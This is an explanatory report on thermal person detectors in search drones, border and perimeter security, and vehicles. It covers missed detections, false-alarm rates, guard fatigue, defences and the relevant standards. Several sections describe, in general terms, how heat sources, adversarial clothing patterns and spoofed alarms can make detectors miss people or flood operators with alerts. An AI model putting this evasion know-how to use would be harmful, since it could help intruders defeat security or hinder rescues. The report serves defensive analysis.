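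The sea is an easier background for detecting people. *Probabilistic Planning for Maritime Search and Rescue* (2023) describes them as bright spots on water of uniform temperature and calculates the probability of detection at each height from the camera's resolution. That calculation can't account for a head that has cooled or is hidden by waves, so the probability is closer to an upper limit than to what a real search would achieve.

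The public datasets are a poor match for real searches. In the 1,988 test images that Büttner and colleagues assembled from operations and exercises, people average 2% of the image's height, compared with 3.9% in HIT-UAV and 6.8% in WiSARD, a wilderness rescue dataset. *Human Detection in UAV Thermal Imagery* adds that existing sets contain few mountain scenes. For their new training set, Büttner and colleagues photographed volunteers posed as injured climbers and skiers, mostly from cable cars, towers and bridges. The volunteers had the right posture but presumably the surface warmth of healthy people.

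### Foil blankets and cold bodies

Foil blankets are common in rescue kits, and half of the mountain rescue teams in a UK survey used blankets or wraps of some kind. Wallner, Salchner and colleagues (2022), in *Rescue blankets as multifunctional rescue equipment in alpine and wilderness emergencies*, write that the foil can help searchers by reflecting daylight, but can also "render detectability impossible" because it reflects the body's infrared radiation back toward the body. Isser, Kranebitter and colleagues (2020) measured the radiation from people under such blankets outdoors in winter and stated their conclusion in the title, *Rescue blankets hamper thermal imaging in search and rescue missions*.

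*Rescue Blankets*, a laboratory study of the same material, instead claims in its abstract that infrared reflection makes people easier to detect in poor visibility. Wallner and colleagues cite that study to support the opposite view, even though the two papers share four authors.

Both claims can be true, because how foil appears depends on what it reflects. Under a clear sky, which is very cold in this band, a blanket on the ground should appear as a dark patch that an alert pilot could notice. Under trees or cloud, it may match the ground. An algorithm that keeps only the hottest pixels, like the one in Tanzania, would reject it either way. These papers show that foil blocks body heat, but they don't give a detection rate for searches, so the size of the risk is unknown.

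The evidence on cold casualties is even weaker. Nilsen warns that a dead body eventually reaches the temperature of its surroundings, and that heavy clothing, sleeping bags and shelters weaken a living person's signal. Both this warning and the claim that soaked or hypothermic people are harder to find rest on professional experience and sound physics rather than measured detection rates.

Searches for animal carcasses offer a rough comparison for searches for dead people. In *Drone-Based Thermal Imaging in the Detection of Wildlife Carcasses and Disease Management*, thermal flights found 38% of all carcasses but only four of the fresh ones (14%). They found 97% of carcasses in meadows and between 24% and 38% of carcasses in forest and deadwood. These rates don't apply to people, whose bodies differ from carcasses in size, covering and decay, but human bodies are probably also easier to find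 in meadows than in woodland.

A visible-light camera is an alternative when the body is cold. Venkat and Anjali flew one over a person who kept still in ordinary clothes. At 60 m and above, the better of their two detectors ranked the person among its 16 strongest candidates in at most 7.5% of samples. When the person wore a bright vest, it did so in 95% of samples at 60 m and 100% at 90 m, but only 33% at 117 m. The test used one site and few samples. Still, a lost hiker in a cold, wet, earth-toned jacket could be nearly invisible to both thermal and visible-light cameras.

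### The cost of following false signals

Sun-warmed rocks were a main source of error on both evening flights at site 2 in Tanzania, where the algorithm produced between 225 and 431 reports for at most seven people found. The rocks also hid people who sat on or beside them. *Rethinking Drone-Based Search and Rescue with Aerial Person Detection* (2021) names summer and rocky ground as the conditions in which background heat masks a person. The problem can continue for a time after dark. Nilsen reports that on cool nights after sunny days, rocks and trees release stored heat and clutter the image.

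A warm trace can also be real but out of date. Residual heat may show where someone was sitting earlier, according to *Thermal imaging or scanning*, guidance from the UK's National Fire Chiefs Council.

The time and effort wasted on a false report depend on the stage at which someone rejects it. The researchers in Tanzania could tell the false detections from people by eye. If a reviewer needed ten seconds per report, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 187 reports from the afternoon flight would take 31 minutes to review, compared with about six minutes for the flight itself. Sending the drone back for a closer look uses battery time. If a ground team of four walks half an hour each way and finds only a warm rock, the search loses four person-hours.

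*A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System* (2022) includes false detections in its Bayesian update. The same reasoning can show when a report is worth following up. Suppose, again with invented inputs, that a small cell has a 1% chance of containing the person, and the detector reports a person in 80% of occupied cells and 5% of empty ones. After a report, the probability that the person is there is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0495), or about 14%. About six in seven such reports are false, but the person is now 14 times as likely to be in that cell as before. That justifies a second look from the air, but perhaps not yet sending a ground team.

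Too many false detections can make a detector useless. Venkat and Anjali describe the search for a missing hiker, Patricia Wu-Murad, in which researchers ran two detection programs on 18,759 color frames. Neither produced a useful lead. The one that had found 84% of people on a standard test set labeled bushes and rocks as people and missed members of the search team. In Venkat and Anjali's tests on color images, their best setup produced 0.64 false detections per frame, or about 77 a minute at two frames per second. Many would be repeats of the same object, but an operator would still need software to group them.

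### Lost people and people in hiding

A lost person who wants to be found has no reason to wear a pattern that defeats detectors. The danger is that something hides them by accident, and a foil blanket is much more likely to do that than adversarial clothing. Some missing people hide out of fear or confusion, but they use whatever cover is nearby.

A detection rate measured on cooperative volunteers would overestimate the chance of finding people who don't want to be found, such as poachers and fugitives, because they can choose their cover and move after the drone has passed. The students in Tanzania stood in for poachers. Chen and colleagues, who work mostly at China's National University of Defense Technology, present their patch as a way to improve the "battlefield survivability of military assets".

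A third party, such as someone who had harmed the missing person, might also want a rescue to fail. The University of Florida warns that the heat-source attacks described earlier could affect drones, but Bhupathiraju and colleagues did not test a drone in flight. The camera they associate with drones also missed the fewest pedestrians. From 100 m, a small lamp would appear only as a dot, not as the shape of a person. A lasting false shape is also unlikely to form after calibration while the drone keeps moving, though one could form while it hovers.

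Hiding someone by compressing the image's contrast seems more feasible from the air. A campfire or a running engine might do this by accident, and a pilot could turn the camera away from it. Anyone who wanted to mislead a search would find it easier to lie about where the person was last seen. That would shift the 60% to the wrong area before the drone took off, and the drone would search there first however good its camera was.

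## What happens when a security system misses an intruder or raises false alarms?

Unlike a lost hiker, an intruder benefits from being missed and can prepare to avoid detection. Guards who have checked hundreds of false alarms may stop responding to real ones. In several documented intrusions, the people monitoring the sensors did not react even though the sensors worked.

### What the detector sets off

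A perimeter camera with a person detector usually sends an alarm and an image to a control room, where a guard decides whether to send someone. Some installations also turn on lights or play a recorded warning without waiting for the guard. A patrol robot carries similar cameras along a route and normally reports to the same kind of control room.

The autonomous towers on US borders automate more of the work. According to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), as summarized by the trade publication Construction Dive, radar detects movement, a camera turns toward it, and software identifies people or vehicles. The tower then alerts Border Patrol agents, who make the final determination. The radar would still detect the movement of someone wearing clothing that defeats the person detector, but the software might classify the wearer as something that needs no alert.

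Staff don't have to watch the pictures from these towers continuously, but they do have to watch those from the oldest remote cameras, according to GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office on the border with Canada. At the end of fiscal year 2024, Border Patrol had filled only 88 of its 115 monitoring jobs along that border.

According to HSToday's summary of an inspector general's review, the newer towers also send alerts straight to agents in the field instead of to a command center. This saves time but removes a person who might have rejected a false alarm. The Markup's *The Future of Border Patrol* (2024) found that CBP aimed to automate nine of 12 surveillance components, up from one, and to largely remove people from the steps between a crossing and the interception. None of these accounts describes a tower that uses force by itself.

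### Why an average detection rate misleads

Thieves, smugglers and saboteurs have reasons to avoid detection, as do people who cross a border without permission to find work or safety. They may be imprisoned or deported if caught, so it is worth their effort to prepare.

In a hypothetical example, a thermal camera detects 98% of people on 345 nights a year and 40% on the other 20, when the background is about as warm as a person. Its average over the year is about 95%, but an intruder who waits for one of those 20 nights has only a 40% chance of being detected.

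Bandlow, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of False and Nuisance Alarms on the Design Optimization*, model an attacker who knows all of a site's defenses. For every path to the target, they calculate the probability that guards intercept the attacker in time, then rate the site by the lowest probability. This rating understates the site's security against a burglar who tries the nearest fence, but one weak path leaves the site vulnerable to anyone who has found it.

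A 2020 RAND study found that border surveillance towers in certain places made it harder for agents to catch people, because crossers went out of their way to avoid them, according to Defense One (2026). Border Patrol officials have described a similar effect as deterrence. Fewer arrests near a tower could mean that people gave up or that they crossed somewhere else, and arrest counts alone don't show which happened.

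Clothing can lower the detection rate further. Some garments have made research detectors miss their wearers in most images at close range. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues report high evasion rates even against detectors that combine visible and thermal images in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*. There seems to be no public record of an intruder using such a garment. Still, a security manager needs to know the detection rate against someone who knows the system and chooses the conditions, and studies of thermal detectors rarely measure it.

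### One real alarm in 1,900

Intrusions are rare at most sites, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. In this illustrative example, a site has 50 cameras, and each raises 0.2 false alarms per night. That makes 10 a night, or 3,650 a year. If two people break in during the year and the system detects 95% of intruders, it produces 1.9 real alarms on average. The share of alarms that are real is

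1.9 / (1.9 + 3,650) = 0.05%

or about one in 1,900. This is the precision defined earlier, which researchers who study alarms call the positive predictive value. The table shows how it changes with other invented inputs.

| Situation | False alarms a year | Real alarms a year | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 3,650 | 1.9 | 1 in 1,900 |
| The system detects every intruder | 3,650 | 2 | 1 in 1,800 |
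| False alarms fall by 90% | 365 | 1.9 | 1 in 190 |
| Both intruders choose a night with 40% detection | 3,650 | 0.8 | 1 in 4,600 |
| Someone spoofs five alarms a night for 30 nights | 3,800 | 1.9 | 1 in 2,000 |

Better detection hardly changes the share because there are only two intrusions to detect. Reducing false alarms helps much more.

The spoofed alarms barely change the yearly figure, but if they all came from one camera, the guard responsible for it would get about 156 false alarms that month instead of six. The guard might reasonably conclude that the camera was faulty and switch it off, leaving a gap that the attacker could use.

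A security system can still be useful when few of its alarms are real. If a guard needs 45 seconds to look at each image, checking all 3,650 takes about 46 hours a year. Walking to the fence for 15 minutes each time would take more than 900 hours. The site can tolerate these false alarms if the images are clear enough for the guard to reject most of them from a desk. But checking images doesn't help with missed detections, because an intruder the detector misses raises no alarm.

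### How people respond to frequent false alarms

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four laboratory experiments on how people deal with unreliable alarms. The 256 participants ran a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm system flagged possible quality problems. The researchers kept the system's technical performance the same but varied how often real problems occurred, so the share of real alarms ranged from 10% to 90%.

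In one experiment, participants who could not check alarms eventually responded to about 16% of them when only 10% were real. If guards did the same, they would respond to only about 15% of intrusions, even with a sensor that detects 95% of intruders. In another experiment, participants could check each alarm against other data, and most did so even when 90% of the alarms were false. But under a heavier workload, three of the 12 participants in the group with the fewest real alarms ignored more than 90% of their alarms, although they could still check them.

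Ignoring alarms was partly rational in these experiments because participants lost no more from a miss than from a false alarm. A guard usually has more to lose from a miss. But one real alarm in ten is far better than one in 1,900. The experiments are good evidence for giving guards a way to check alarms, but they can't be used to predict how many alarms a guard would ignore.

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), participants classified simulated alarms about intrusions into computer networks. Their median precision was 47% lower when 86% of the alarms were false than when 50% were, and they were 40% slower. The drop in precision may not reflect worse judgment. Someone who accepts 80% of real alarms and 20% of false ones at both rates would have a precision of 80% when half the alarms are false and 39% when 86% are, a similar drop. The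 slower work is better evidence that frequent false alarms affected the participants themselves.

Even a guard who trusts every alarm can respond too late if others are waiting. Bandlow and colleagues point out that analyses of security sites usually assume an operator who is ready at once and never ignores an alarm. They use queueing theory to estimate the delay. For a single operator, the average wait before an alarm gets attention is

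W = (1 + C²) / 2 × ρ / (1 − ρ) × t

where t is the average time needed to assess an alarm, C measures how much that time varies, and ρ is the share of the operator's time that alarms take up. With the paper's invented inputs of 45 seconds for t and 0.1 for C, one operator can assess at most 1,920 alarms a day. At 960 alarms a day, the average wait is 23 seconds. At 1,440 it is 68 seconds, and at 1,800 it is 5.7 minutes. The guards in the paper's example need about 70 seconds to reach an intruder, so at the highest of these rates the queue would delay them far more than the journey. Someone who spoofed enough alarms could slow the response even if no guard lost trust in the system.

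Border Patrol has faced alarm rates this high. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of Remote Surveillance Technology Along U.S. Land Borders* (2005) examined five days of records from three sectors on the border with Mexico. Most alerts came from buried ground sensors, not thermal cameras. The sensors produced 29,710 alerts, or about 1,980 per sector per day, which led to 252 apprehensions. Staff never found the cause of 62% of the alerts, because they couldn't pass the alerts on in time, no agent was free, or the agent took too long to get there. Of the alerts they could explain, more than 90% were false alarms, set off by local traffic, trains, animals and other causes. At one center, a single employee handled the radio, the sensor alerts and 32 cameras.

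Those figures are two decades old, and the technology has improved. About 60% of the ground sensors on the northern border now send photographs or video, according to GAO. If staff have time to look at the images, they can use them to check alarms. In the laboratory, this kind of check made participants less likely to ignore alarms.

### Failures in guard duty and military trials

The most detailed reports of failures come from the border between the two Koreas. In July 2020, surveillance equipment recorded a man seven times as he crossed to the North, but sentries took him for floating debris (Yang, *Captured 7 Times on Military Surveillance Equipment During Defection to North Korea*). That November, a North Korean civilian stayed free for about 14 hours after crossing a fence whose sensors had malfunctioned (The Korea Times, 2023). In February 2021, cameras filmed a man 10 times after he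 swam ashore in the South, but soldiers did not respond to the alarms (The Korea Times, *North Korean man caught on CCTV cameras 10 times*, 2021). In January 2022, six soldiers responded to a fence alarm and found nobody. A thermal device later spotted the person, but officers misjudged which way the person was crossing (Associated Press, 2022).

The 2021 case is the closest to the laboratory findings. KTTZ, a US public radio station, reported that one soldier ignored an alarm because he believed it was an error, and another missed the next alarm while on a work call. The reports don't include the number of false alarms the soldiers had dealt with before, so the cause may have been poor discipline rather than lost trust. None of the four reports describes an attempt to deceive a detector. Better sensors would have helped in November 2020, but in the other three cases the equipment had recorded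 the person.

In a military trial, a person detector developed for DARPA, the US defense research agency, failed to detect any of the eight Marines who tried to approach it, according to Inquirer Technology's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes*, which draws on Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*. *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (Hauptman, 2023) reports that the Marines needed only a day to find ways around it. Both articles retell an anecdote, and neither gives a detection rate for people walking normally or describes a thermal camera. Still, the trial suggests that a prepared person can evade a detector without specially designed clothing.

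### Harm to bystanders

A person detector can't tell an intruder from a resident, a hiker or a maintenance worker, so it can correctly detect a person and still give the guard a false alarm. At a border, an armed agent may then confront someone who has done nothing wrong. The same can happen when the detector reports a person who isn't there, if the agent arrives expecting an intruder and meets a passerby. Someone could also cause such an encounter on purpose by spoofing a detection.

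A false alarm is more dangerous if it comes with a threatening label. CBP has certified towers from General Dynamics Information Technology, according to HSToday's *GDIT's Autonomous Surveillance Towers Certified by U.S. Customs and Border Protection*. Defense One reports that the company uses models trained to recognize, among other things, a person with "a long rifle" and a person with a backpack that might hold contraband. If such a model mistook a hiker's tripod for a rifle, agents would arrive expecting a gun, though this would be less likely if someone had time to look at the image first.

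There appears to be no documented case of a false thermal detection leading to an injury. The closest reporting is a Marshall Project (2026) article on immigration enforcement, which describes face recognition as prone to false positives. Its error rate can't be applied to person detectors, because face recognition can mistake one person for another, while a person detector can report someone who isn't there. With either technology, the harm depends largely on what officers do before checking the result.

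### The privacy objection

Some people object to these systems even when they work correctly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, has mapped about 300 surveillance towers between California and Texas, some of them in densely populated areas, according to Axios' *U.S. deploys AI in "virtual border wall"* (2023). In April 2026, EFF reported that CBP had asked to install an autonomous tower on a ridge overlooking most of San Clemente, California. CBP says the tower is for watching activity at sea, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported: CBP seeks to install surveillance tower in populous CA city* (2026). The objection is that the tower could also watch residents from that position.

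Automation strengthens this argument. When staff had to watch every picture, their limited time restricted how many people the agency could follow. A tower that needs no continuous monitoring removes much of that limit. Biddle reports in *Border Patrol Wants Advanced AI to Spy on American Cities* that CBP also used a presentation to ask companies for drones, seismic sensors and technology that can see through walls.

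Supporters can reply that the towers help agents cover remote areas, and Axios reports that the towers have backing from both parties. A thermal image rarely shows a face clearly enough to identify someone, so a thermal camera alone reveals less than a visible-light camera. But it can follow a person in the dark, and many border towers carry both kinds of camera.

Fewer false alarms would spare residents some needless encounters with agents, but would not satisfy people who don't want the government to track them at all. These people benefit when a detector misses them, and they might wear clothing that defeats detectors as a protest or for protection. A guard who stops someone in such clothing can't tell from it whether they came to break in or only wanted to avoid being watched.

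## Which defences work, and what do they leave open?

Published tests support two kinds of defence. Changes to the processing inside the camera counter heat sources, and adversarial training helps a detector find people wearing heat-altering patterns. The tests of the camera changes didn't include an attacker who knew about them, and detectors with adversarial training still missed many people wearing simulated patches. Other sensors and more cautious behaviour by the whole system should reduce the remaining risk, but almost no one has measured how much they help when a thermal camera is wrong.

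### Changes inside the camera

Bhupathiraju and colleagues developed a separate fix for each of the three camera faults they found. The equalization fix uses the image's histogram, which counts the pixels at each raw value. A hot object produces a sharp spike in the histogram. The modified algorithm finds such spikes and leaves them out when it assigns gray levels, so the hot object no longer takes up most of the range. In the earlier example with invented values, where a hot object lowered a person's brightness from 148 to 20, leaving out the object's pixels would restore the brightness to 148.

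To test this fix, the team photographed a standing pedestrian with a heat source in view, taking 100 images at each of four distances. Faster R-CNN found the pedestrian in every image at 5 and 10 meters, in 98.1% at 15 meters and in 96.3% at 20 meters. Without the fix, the same detector had missed the pedestrian in at least 90% of images from two of the cameras in the robot tests. The improvement is large, but the test covered only one detector and a pedestrian who stood still. The team also reports in the study's introduction that the fix reduced the loss in mAP from 50% to 4%, but it describes no mAP test in its account of the defense experiments, so the detection rates are better evidence.

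The team checked the new algorithm for side effects on 565 driving images that contained only natural heat sources, such as sunlight. Its output had an average structural similarity of 0.96 (1 means identical) to that of ordinary plateau equalization at a suitable setting, but the team reports no detection rates for these images. The algorithm could make a distant pedestrian fainter without changing the average much, because the pedestrian covers so few pixels.

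The calibration fix counts how many images in a row have raised each pixel's offset. Once the count passes a limit, the camera stops updating that pixel until the average offset falls again. This limits the error that a hot object can cause by staying in one place. With this change, the false shape disappeared from a recording made with the Boson.

The team also checked that the calibration fix doesn't erase real people. A pedestrian stood 5 meters from the camera for five minutes with the heat source present, and the detector still found them with 92% confidence. The person's small movements made the offsets fluctuate, so the algorithm paused its updates for only 3.6 seconds in total. Pausing might also delay the correction of genuine drift, such as when a camera warms up after being switched on, but the team reports no test of this.

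The third fix removes lens reflections. A reflection appears as far from the optical center as its source, but on the opposite side. The algorithm detects regions much hotter than a person, so people don't trigger it, and darkens the pixels at the mirrored position. It removed every reflection in the team's tests.

The algorithm could darken a real pedestrian who is standing where a reflection would appear. If a hot exhaust pipe appears 120 pixels left of center, the algorithm darkens the area 120 pixels right of center, and anyone standing there becomes fainter. This could happen in ordinary traffic, but the study doesn't report testing it.

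None of these tests included an attacker who knew about the fix. Each algorithm looks for a particular sign of the attack, which an attacker could try to avoid producing. Avoiding it would probably make the attack harder or weaker, so the fixes should still help. But the success rates of 96% to 100% apply only to the original attacks.

Most vehicle builders would also need the camera maker's help to install the fixes. The Boson is a partial exception because it can output raw images from before equalization, so a builder could replace that step.

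Simpler measures also have drawbacks. According to Bhupathiraju and colleagues, a plateau limit that adapts to each scene reduces the compression but makes the same temperature look different from one scene to the next. A lens hood blocks some reflections but narrows the view, which may be acceptable for a fixed security camera but less so for a vehicle.

### Training the detector

In adversarial training, developers alter training images so that the current model gets them wrong, then train the model to give the right answer. They repeat this as the model improves. The model usually becomes less accurate on unaltered images.

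Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*, tried to reduce this cost by using a regularity of thermal images. The brightness of people and cars changes with the weather, but which of the two is brighter stays the same in most images. For each training image, the method ranks the object classes by average brightness, once using the correct boxes and once using the detector's boxes. It compares the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

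ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (K × (K² − 1))

where K is the number of classes in the image and d is the difference between a class's two ranks. The value is 1 if the rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The method then multiplies the image's training error by

w = 1 − ln(0.5 × ρ + 1)

This weight is 0.59 for matching rankings and 1.69 for reversed ones, so an image counts almost three times as much in training when the model gets the order backwards. A second weight favors images whose classes usually keep the same order, but it changes the total by only about 5% either way.

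The table compares three versions of each detector: one without a defense, one with an existing form of adversarial training, and one that also uses the thermal ranking. Each cell gives the mAP out of 100 on unaltered images, followed by the mAP under attack.

| Detector and dataset | No defense | Adversarial training | With thermal ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8, FLIR ADAS | 68.7 / 7.9 | 59.2 / 45.2 | 63.6 / 52.9 |
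| Faster R-CNN, FLIR ADAS | 64.2 / 10.2 | 59.4 / 51.2 | 62.3 / 55.4 |
| DINO (a transformer), FLIR ADAS | 76.7 / 11.5 | 71.8 / 61.6 | 73.4 / 67.4 |
| YOLOv8, KAIST | 74.9 / 7.2 | 62.0 / 50.5 | 67.2 / 56.6 |

For YOLOv8 on FLIR ADAS, the full method lowers mAP by 5.1 points on ordinary images and raises it by 45 points under attack. Judged on mAP alone, the defended model is better on average only if attacks affect more than about one image in ten, and very few operators face attacks that often. Without an attacker, the training raised the score on images with random noise from 45.6 to 51.2 but lowered it on blurred images from 46.6 to 44.4.

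The attack in the table can slightly change any pixel in the image, which neither a garment nor a heat lamp can do. Zhao and colleagues also ran a more realistic test by simulating an infrared patch on pedestrians. The best version of YOLOv8 still missed 65.63% of them, compared with 71.39% for the version trained adversarially without the thermal ranking. The large gains in the table are therefore a poor guide to how well the method would protect against patterned clothing. They may also be slightly too high, because the team chose which version of each model to report partly by its score against the same attack.

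The thermal ranking is probably least useful in hot weather, when the background can appear warmer than people. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that extreme temperatures, or a hot object covering much of the view, could disrupt the temperature relationships their method relies on. The method adds about 4% to the training time but doesn't slow the finished detector.

Hu and colleagues tested adversarial training as a defence against their own universal pattern. In digital images, the pattern defeated an undefended YOLOv3 in 86.21% of cases. After the team retrained the detector on images that included the pattern, the rate fell to 28.16%. They then designed a new pattern against the retrained detector, which succeeded in 36.89% of cases, so most of the improvement remained when the attacker adapted to the defence.

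This result is encouraging, but the study doesn't report how well the retrained detector performs on ordinary images. A detector that reports people too readily would also resist the pattern well. The retraining used the same type of pattern as the attack, so a garment with a different design might fool the detector more often.

Image restoration worked much less well. This defence tries to remove the pattern and fill in what was behind it before the image reaches the detector. The attack still succeeded in 66.09% of cases, although the restoration was "non-blind", which normally means the software is told where the damaged area is. Hu and colleagues explain that the pattern is made of smooth areas that blend with the person's shape. Removing them can also remove the heat the detector needs to recognise a person.

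Other methods can prove that a detector's answer won't change under limited alterations to the image. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* says they need so much computation that they are hard to use in a vehicle that must react in real time.

### Adding a second sensor

A second sensor can reduce either missed detections or false ones, depending on how the system combines them. If a detection by either sensor is enough, the system misses a person only when both sensors do. If the system requires a detection from both, it rejects most false detections but misses anyone whom either sensor misses. The table shows this for a thermal camera and a visible-light camera, using invented miss rates and assuming that the two cameras' errors are independent.

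| Situation | Thermal misses | Visible-light misses | System misses if one detection is enough | System misses if both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 5% | 5% | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Darkness | 5% | 80% | 4% | 81% |
| Daylight, attack on the thermal camera | 95% | 5% | 4.75% | 95.25% |
| Darkness, attack on the thermal camera | 95% | 80% | 76% | 99% |

If each of two cameras falsely detects a person in 2% of scenes, the system does so in about 4% of scenes when one detection is enough and in 0.04% when both must detect a person.

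By day, the visible-light camera can make up for almost all of the damage from a thermal attack. In darkness it can't, and requiring both cameras to agree would make the system miss most people even without an attacker, so designers let fusion rely on the thermal image at night. The survey warns that a missing visible-light detection at night is not evidence that a thermal detection is false. It recommends weighting each sensor by its reliability in the current conditions, which requires the system to detect when the thermal image is unreliable as well as when the visible one is.

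The calculation is also too optimistic if a single condition can disable both sensors. Suppose that neither camera works in dense fog, which is present for 1% of the time. In the daylight example, the chance that both miss a person rises from 0.25% to

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1.25%

or five times as much. Adding a third camera that fails in the same fog could not bring it below 1%. Independence can also fail because of an attacker, since some garments already defeat research detectors that combine visible and thermal images.

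Other types of sensor are more likely to fail at different times from a thermal camera, but they have weaknesses too. Bhupathiraju and colleagues point out that fog and rain scatter and absorb lidar's laser pulses, which reduces its range in some of the conditions for which carmakers want thermal cameras. Radar works better in bad weather, but its resolution is too low to show fine detail. It could help reject a false person by showing that nothing is there, but this wouldn't be certain, because a person reflects radar much more weakly than a car does. The team's experiments included neither sensor.

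### Checking over time and watching for implausible heat

Tracking software could reject a dark patch left by calibration because the patch doesn't grow as the car moves forward. With the camera from the earlier distance example, an adult grows from 28.8 to 36 pixels tall in the 0.9 seconds a car takes to close from 50 to 40 meters at 40 km/h. Only a person moving ahead of the car at 40 km/h would stay the same size, so the software could safely ignore the patch. The check fails at walking speed, because a pedestrian may be walking ahead of a delivery robot or a slow car at the same speed.

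Lens reflections should be harder to reject by their movement, because a reflection mirrors its source and so grows and drifts outward as the vehicle approaches, much as a real person's image does. Tracking also can't recover a person the detector never picks up, as happened with the Boson in the 40 km/h test.

A camera could also warn the vehicle about implausible readings, such as an object far hotter than anything else in view or a sudden loss of contrast across the image. Bhupathiraju and colleagues consider it difficult to tell deliberate false shapes from natural ones, such as heat reflections, but that distinction isn't needed for a warning about image quality, because an exhaust pipe that hides a pedestrian is as dangerous as a heat lamp that does. However, exhausts and sunlit metal are common, so a sensitive alarm might sound constantly. There seem to be no published figures for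 how often it would.

Heat alarms offer little protection against materials worn on the body. According to the survey, clothing with warm and cold areas, bulb boards and large heaters can produce thermal shapes that pass simple physical checks.

### What the whole system can do

When a thermal camera becomes unreliable, the simplest response is to slow down. The highest speed from which a car can stop within the distance d at which it reliably detects people is

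v = √(a² × t² + 2 × a × d) − a × t

where t is the delay and a the deceleration. With the invented values used earlier (0.3 seconds and 7 m/s²), the limit is 78 km/h for a range of 40 meters, 53 km/h for 20 meters and 36 km/h for 10 meters. A car whose detection range has halved would therefore have to slow by about a third. This helps only if the detector still finds people at the shorter range, and only if the car knows that its range has shrunk. It also gives an easier target to anyone who wants to delay a vehicle, because setting off the warning would be enough.

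Handing control to a person works if that person has enough time and a better view. The operator in Tempe got no warning and was not watching the road. A search pilot has more time, but a hot object spoils the pilot's thermal image too, so switching to visible light would help more during the day than continuing to watch the thermal image.

A search team can limit the harm from a missed person by recording how uncertain its search was. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance the missing person is in an area. If they are, there is a 70% chance that they are warm and in the open, where a flight detects 90% of people, and a 30% chance that they are cold or covered, where it detects 10%. The chance that a flight misses someone who is there is

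0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 34%

After an empty flight, the probability that the person is in the area falls to about 34%, instead of the 13% that a team would calculate if it assumed 90% detection throughout. If the person is there, the chance that they are cold or covered has risen from 30% to 79%. A second empty flight in the same conditions would lower the probability that they are in the area only to 27%. The team would do better to mark the area as uncertain and send people on foot, or to fly again with a different sensor.

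### When stricter filtering hides real people

Most ways of removing false detections also remove some real people. A higher confidence threshold discards people who appear faint in the image, and a rule that requires several detections in a row can discard people who are visible only briefly. Software that ignores shapes with a constant size and position might also ignore someone standing in front of a stopped car, which could then drive off.

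Whether a stricter filter is worthwhile depends on how often each error occurs and how much harm it does. For example, a hypothetical filter might remove 90% of false persons and 5% of real ones. If a group of cars would otherwise brake for 1,000 false persons and 100 real ones, the filter prevents 900 needless stops but makes the cars miss five more people. The filter is an improvement only if missing a person is less than 180 times as bad as braking for no reason, which few carmakers could argue is true at normal road speeds.

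The same filter might suit a security system. In the earlier example with 3,650 false alarms and two intrusions a year, it would save a guard about 41 hours of checking images a year and miss roughly one more intruder every ten years. A search team has less reason to use it, because someone can reject most false reports by eye within seconds, and the one person they are looking for might be among the 5% of real people the filter rejects.

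The estimate for the security system assumes that intruders don't know how the filter works. An intruder who learns which real people it discards can try to look like them, and could then be discarded on almost every attempt instead of 5% of the time. The survey recommends testing both how many spoofed detections a defense stops and how many genuine hazards it misses when the other sensors are unreliable. Of the camera fixes, only the calibration fix came with a test of whether it hid a real person, and that test used a single pedestrian.

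## What do standards and laws already require?

The rules for road vehicles require makers to deal with broken hardware, poor perception and hacking, but none of the main ones requires a test in which someone uses heat to deceive a thermal camera. The EU AI Act comes closest, because it requires protection against inputs designed to make a model fail. That requirement will cover person detectors at Europe's borders from December 2027, but it won't apply directly to those in cars. Intrusion alarms have long had official tests, but there appears to be none for how well a drone's thermal camera and detector find people.

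### Faults, weak performance and hacking

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics or software malfunction. ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as designed but performs too poorly to be safe, such as a detector that misses people in hot weather. Engineers call this subject SOTIF, short for "safety of the intended functionality". ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to AI components and covers topics such as the choice of training data.

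Under ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard, the maker lists what needs protection, works out how someone could attack it, and rates the possible damage and the difficulty of the attack. To get a vehicle approved in the EU, Japan and other places that apply UN Regulation 155, a carmaker needs an approved system for managing cybersecurity and has to do this kind of risk analysis for each type of vehicle. The US doesn't apply the regulation. Carmakers there certify their own vehicles, and federal guidance on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary.

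The table shows where different causes of the same missed pedestrian belong.

| Why the car misses the person | Standard or regulation |
|---|---|
| A circuit in the thermal camera fails | ISO 26262 |
| A truck's hot exhaust compresses the image's contrast | ISO 21448 |
| The training images included too few people in hot weather | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Someone breaks into the car's network and alters the image | ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 |
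| Someone puts a heat source at the roadside | Unclear |
| The pedestrian's clothing breaks up their thermal outline | ISO 21448 if by accident, unclear if on purpose |

### The heat source at the roadside

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so it offers little help when a working camera loses a pedestrian because of a heat lamp. ISO 21448 covers weaknesses like the camera's poor image processing around hot objects, but it excludes cybersecurity threats, and here someone is using the lamp deliberately. The cybersecurity rules cover deliberate acts, but they deal mostly with networks, software and radio links, and this attacker doesn't break into a computer.

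There is a good argument that the cybersecurity rules apply anyway. ISO/SAE 21434 treats data integrity as something to protect, and a false thermal image is corrupted data, whatever the cause. UN Regulation 155 lists sensor interference as a threat and requires makers to consider any other relevant risk. But that entry is among the threats to a vehicle's connectivity, and a thermal camera isn't an external connection in the usual sense. A maker could leave heat sources out of its assessment in good faith, and an authority could approve the vehicle without noticing the omission.

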